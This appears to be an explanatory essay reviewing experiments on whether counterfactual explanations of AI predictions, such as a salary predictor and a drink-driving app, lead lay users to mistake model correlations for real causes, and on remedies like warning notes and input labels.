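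Prompting people to think "if only" may not by itself raise their ratings. Some of the students completed an "if only" sentence before giving their rating, and they rated the choice of drug no higher than students who didn't (5.23 against 5.67, a difference that could be due to chance). McCloy and Byrne suggest that the students who completed the sentence may have been thinking about the accident or other events in the story.

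Mandel (2003) compared the two kinds of thinking in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*. In one experiment, 192 undergraduates recalled a conflict with someone close to them. Half thought about what one of the people involved could have done differently, and half about what that person had done. Counterfactual thinking did not lead to stronger causal judgements overall, and for conflicts in the past month it led to weaker ones. Two further experiments found no reliable difference. Mandel argues that "If only I hadn't left work late, I would have avoided the accident" and "Given that I left work late, I was caught in the accident" mean roughly the same thing. If so, a lender couldn't prevent a causal reading by telling our applicant "We refused you because your income was £30,000" instead of "With £36,000 we would have approved you."

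People also don't call everything that follows "if only" a cause. Byrne describes a case in which a drunk driver hits a man driving home by an unusual route. People name the drunk driver as the cause, but they tend to think "If only he had taken his usual route." This distinction may matter little to somebody who wants advice, because a change that would have led to a better result looks worth making whether or not people would call its absence the cause.

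### Advice for a friend

An explanation can correctly identify what affects a model's output and still wrongly imply that the same thing affects the real outcome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists this among four ways that explanations of a model and of the world can be related or confused. Tešić and Hahn tested whether people draw that false conclusion in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022).

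In the first experiment, 93 people imagined that a good friend, Tom, had asked them how to increase his salary. They considered nine factors. An advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors plausibly affect pay, while an office plant and a smart watch plausibly don't. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to be results of a high salary than causes of it. The other two factors were hours of sleep and regular skiing trips.

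Participants were in one of three groups:

- The *control* group considered the factors without hearing about any AI system.
- The *prediction* group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The *explanation* group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

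For each factor, participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to say whether they would expect employees with that characteristic to earn more, how confident they were in this answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more. The first question is about prediction, so a high answer is reasonable for a penthouse, which is a good sign of a high salary. The third is about causes, because renting a penthouse is good advice only if it would raise Tom's pay.

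The explanation group was more willing than either of the other groups to recommend acting on the factors. The p-value for each comparison was below 0.001, so a difference at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments if the explanations had no effect. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the explanations did not noticeably change how well people expected the factors to predict salary (p = 0.36). The group's greater willingness to recommend action therefore apparently did not come from thinking the factors were better predictors.

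The effect that Tešić and Hahn found was small, with differences between the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation in the answers (η² = 0.03). Recommendations about the degree and the sector were high in all the groups and did not differ significantly, perhaps because they had little room to rise. The difference came from the other seven factors, for which participants had less reason to expect any benefit.

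### The warning note

Tešić and Hahn thought their first experiment had too few participants for an effect of this size, so they recruited 271 people for a second. It repeated the three groups and added three more that saw a warning. The warning for the explanation group said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it, and that the explanations describe only these correlations. Participants saw the warning on a separate page and again before they answered the questions.

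The table shows the p-values for the recommendations, from the full list of comparisons that Tešić and Hahn provide.

| Group with higher recommendations | Group with lower recommendations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, no note | Control, no note | below 0.001 |
| Explanation, no note | Prediction, no note | 0.02 |
| Explanation, no note | Explanation, with note | 0.01 |
| Explanation, with note | Control, no note | below 0.001 |

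The explanations raised recommendations again, although the evidence was weaker than in the first experiment. The note reduced recommendations to about the level in the groups that saw only a prediction, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.63).

This time, the prediction alone also raised recommendations above those of the control group, which it had not done in the first experiment (p = 0.74). Merely learning that an AI system used a factor seems to have made some people more willing to act on it. The note did not significantly lower recommendations in the prediction group, and people who saw both the explanations and the note were still more willing to recommend the factors than people who had heard nothing about AI.

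### Other possible reasons for the result

The researchers invented both the AI system and the list of factors. This let them include an office plant, which few people would otherwise recommend as a way to earn more, but it also meant that participants had no real money or career at stake. Someone who would tell an imaginary friend to buy a plant to earn more might not spend £20 on one themselves.

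A recommendation is also an indirect measure of a belief about causes. Participants might have recommended a plant because it was cheap and could do no harm, though this would apply to all three groups. Reading "if Tom had owned an office plant" may also simply have made them think of buying one. *Counterfactual Thinking Facilitates Intention* describes experiments in which people who had just made a counterfactual judgement responded faster to a statement of intention with the same content. The explanations could have prompted recommendations in a similar way, without changing anybody's view of what causes high salaries. Asking participants directly whether Tom's pay would rise if he bought a plant would help to separate these possibilities.

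The explanation group also had more information than the prediction group. It learned that each factor was enough, by itself, to change the system's prediction, while participants in the prediction group read that they did not know how important each factor was. Another group could have read, without any "if", that the system gave the office plant a lot of weight. If that group had made the same recommendations as the explanation group, the cause would have been learning that the factor was important, not the counterfactual wording. Mandel's results make this a serious possibility.

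Some increase in causal belief may be reasonable. Two things that go together are more likely to be cause and effect than two that don't, so learning that plants and pay are correlated gives a person slightly more reason to think that plants help. The participants' answers about prediction partly account for this, since they hardly differed between the prediction and explanation groups, while the recommendations did. But with about 30 people per group in the first experiment and 45 in the second, a modest difference in those answers could have gone unnoticed.

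Tešić and Hahn point out that they studied only one topic, which most people know something about. They expect the effect to be at least as large for unfamiliar topics, because in their data explanations consistently raised recommendations for factors that people thought were only weakly related to salary. They also suggest that explanations involving several factors at once might affect causal beliefs less. The second experiment used the same materials as the first, so it confirms the result for Tom's salary but doesn't test either idea.

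### "If" and "because" in a drink-driving app

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared counterfactual and causal explanations in an experiment about understanding a model. The experiment used an imaginary app that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach.

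The 127 participants first judged 40 cases. After each one, they saw the app's answer and a message that varied by group. For a man called John, the counterfactual group read that 3 units of alcohol instead of 4 would have kept him under the limit. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations.

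| Group | Correct answers, all 80 cases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got three or four more cases right than the control group, the only significant difference in accuracy. Its lead over the causal group was fewer than two correct answers, which could easily be due to chance, yet it was clearly more satisfied and trusting than that group. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal statements disappointed people because they repeated a detail already on the screen, while the counterfactual statements supplied a new value. They also warn that an explanation can make people feel better about a system without teaching them how it works.

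Practice helped with gender and stomach fullness, which each had only two possible values, but not with the three numerical inputs. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations did not cause it. People who use a what-if tool may find it easier to learn the effect of a yes-or-no input than the effect of a numerical one such as income.

Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactual explanations help people reason about which inputs matter to the app. They did not ask what participants believed about alcohol itself. A causal reading would have done little harm here, because drinking fewer units does lower a person's blood alcohol. A harder test would have used an app that had learned from police records that people who drive home from weddings are often over the limit.

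Later experiments looked at people's own decisions as well as their predictions. Celar, in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, found that people's own decisions were more accurate after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones, but only when the AI system's decisions were right. This fits the rest of the evidence, because if counterfactual explanations help people absorb what a system has learned, the benefit depends on whether what it learned is true.

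People can also be wrong about causes inside an AI system. In an experiment reported in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read reasoning written by language models and tried to identify which parts depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when a large majority chose the same answer, it was correct only 40% of the time. Agreement among users about a cause therefore does not confirm that they are right.

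### Reading about a change or making it oneself

The participants in these experiments read explanations that the researchers had prepared. People using a what-if tool make the changes themselves, which could strengthen or weaken their tendency to read the model's responses as real causes.

The tendency to read a model's responses as real causes could be stronger with what-if testing because people ordinarily learn about causes by acting on things. Somebody who presses a switch and sees a lamp come on has good reason to think that the switch controls the lamp. Moving a slider and seeing Tom's predicted salary rise looks much the same, but the user is changing only the prediction. Each test also shows the result of a specific alternative, which is the kind of information that raised the causal ratings in the painkiller experiment. Users who mainly test the factors they already believe in will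 collect results that seem to support those beliefs.

A user who runs the tests, however, sees results that an explanation would leave out. In the salary experiments, all nine explanations described a change that reversed the prediction. Someone editing Tom's profile by hand would probably find that several changes made no difference. In the painkiller experiment, students thought the choice of drug was less important when the alternative led to the same result. They also thought it was less important after completing an "even if" sentence (4.82, compared with 5.67 for students who completed no sentence). Seeing unchanged outputs might therefore discourage people from assuming that every input has an effect. But if the model ignores something that does affect pay, unchanged outputs could also lead people to think it has no effect.

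Users might also try an absurd change. Someone who gives Tom a penthouse and sees his predicted salary jump may realise that the model uses signs of wealth as well as sources of it. But this only works if they know enough to recognise the absurdity. Most people know that a penthouse doesn't raise anyone's pay, while far fewer know whether an unusual blood test result is a cause or an effect of a disease.

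An experiment could compare editing a profile with reading about the edits. Half the participants would edit Tom's profile, and each of the others would read an account of one editor's changes and their results. Everyone would then say whether Tom's salary would rise if he really made each change. Any difference between the groups would come from doing the editing, since both would have the same information.

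### Warnings, labels and locked inputs

Of the obvious remedies, the warning note has the best evidence, because Tešić and Hahn compared people who saw it with people who didn't. But participants saw the note more than once in a session of about nine minutes. A single line under a credit score simulator might have less effect, and regular users might stop reading it. Participants may also have inferred from the note which answers the researchers wanted. If they were only trying to please the researchers, though, we might expect the prediction group to have lowered its recommendations too after seeing a very similar note, and there was no clear drop.

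Labelling the output as a prediction is probably not enough to stop people from treating the factors as real causes. People in the salary experiments read that "the AI system would have predicted" a higher salary, and they still became more willing to recommend the factors. The label may have helped somewhat, but no group read the blunter version, "If Tom had owned an office plant, he would have earned more," for comparison. The drink-driving explanations used blunt wording, but that experiment measured something else, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the label helped.

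An interface can also show which inputs a person cannot change, for example by locking age and place of birth. None of these experiments tested this, and there is reason to doubt that it would prevent the mistake. Tom can easily buy an office plant, and some of the questions about recommendations told participants to assume that he had the necessary time and money. If the software locks his age but not the plant, he may take the unlocked inputs as a list of things worth trying.

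A more useful label would show Tom whether changing an input would affect his salary. A designer could write the label for the penthouse from common sense, because high earners rent expensive flats but renting one won't get you a pay rise. To write the label for hours of sleep, the designer would need evidence about what happens to people's earnings when they start sleeping more, which the model's predictions can't provide.
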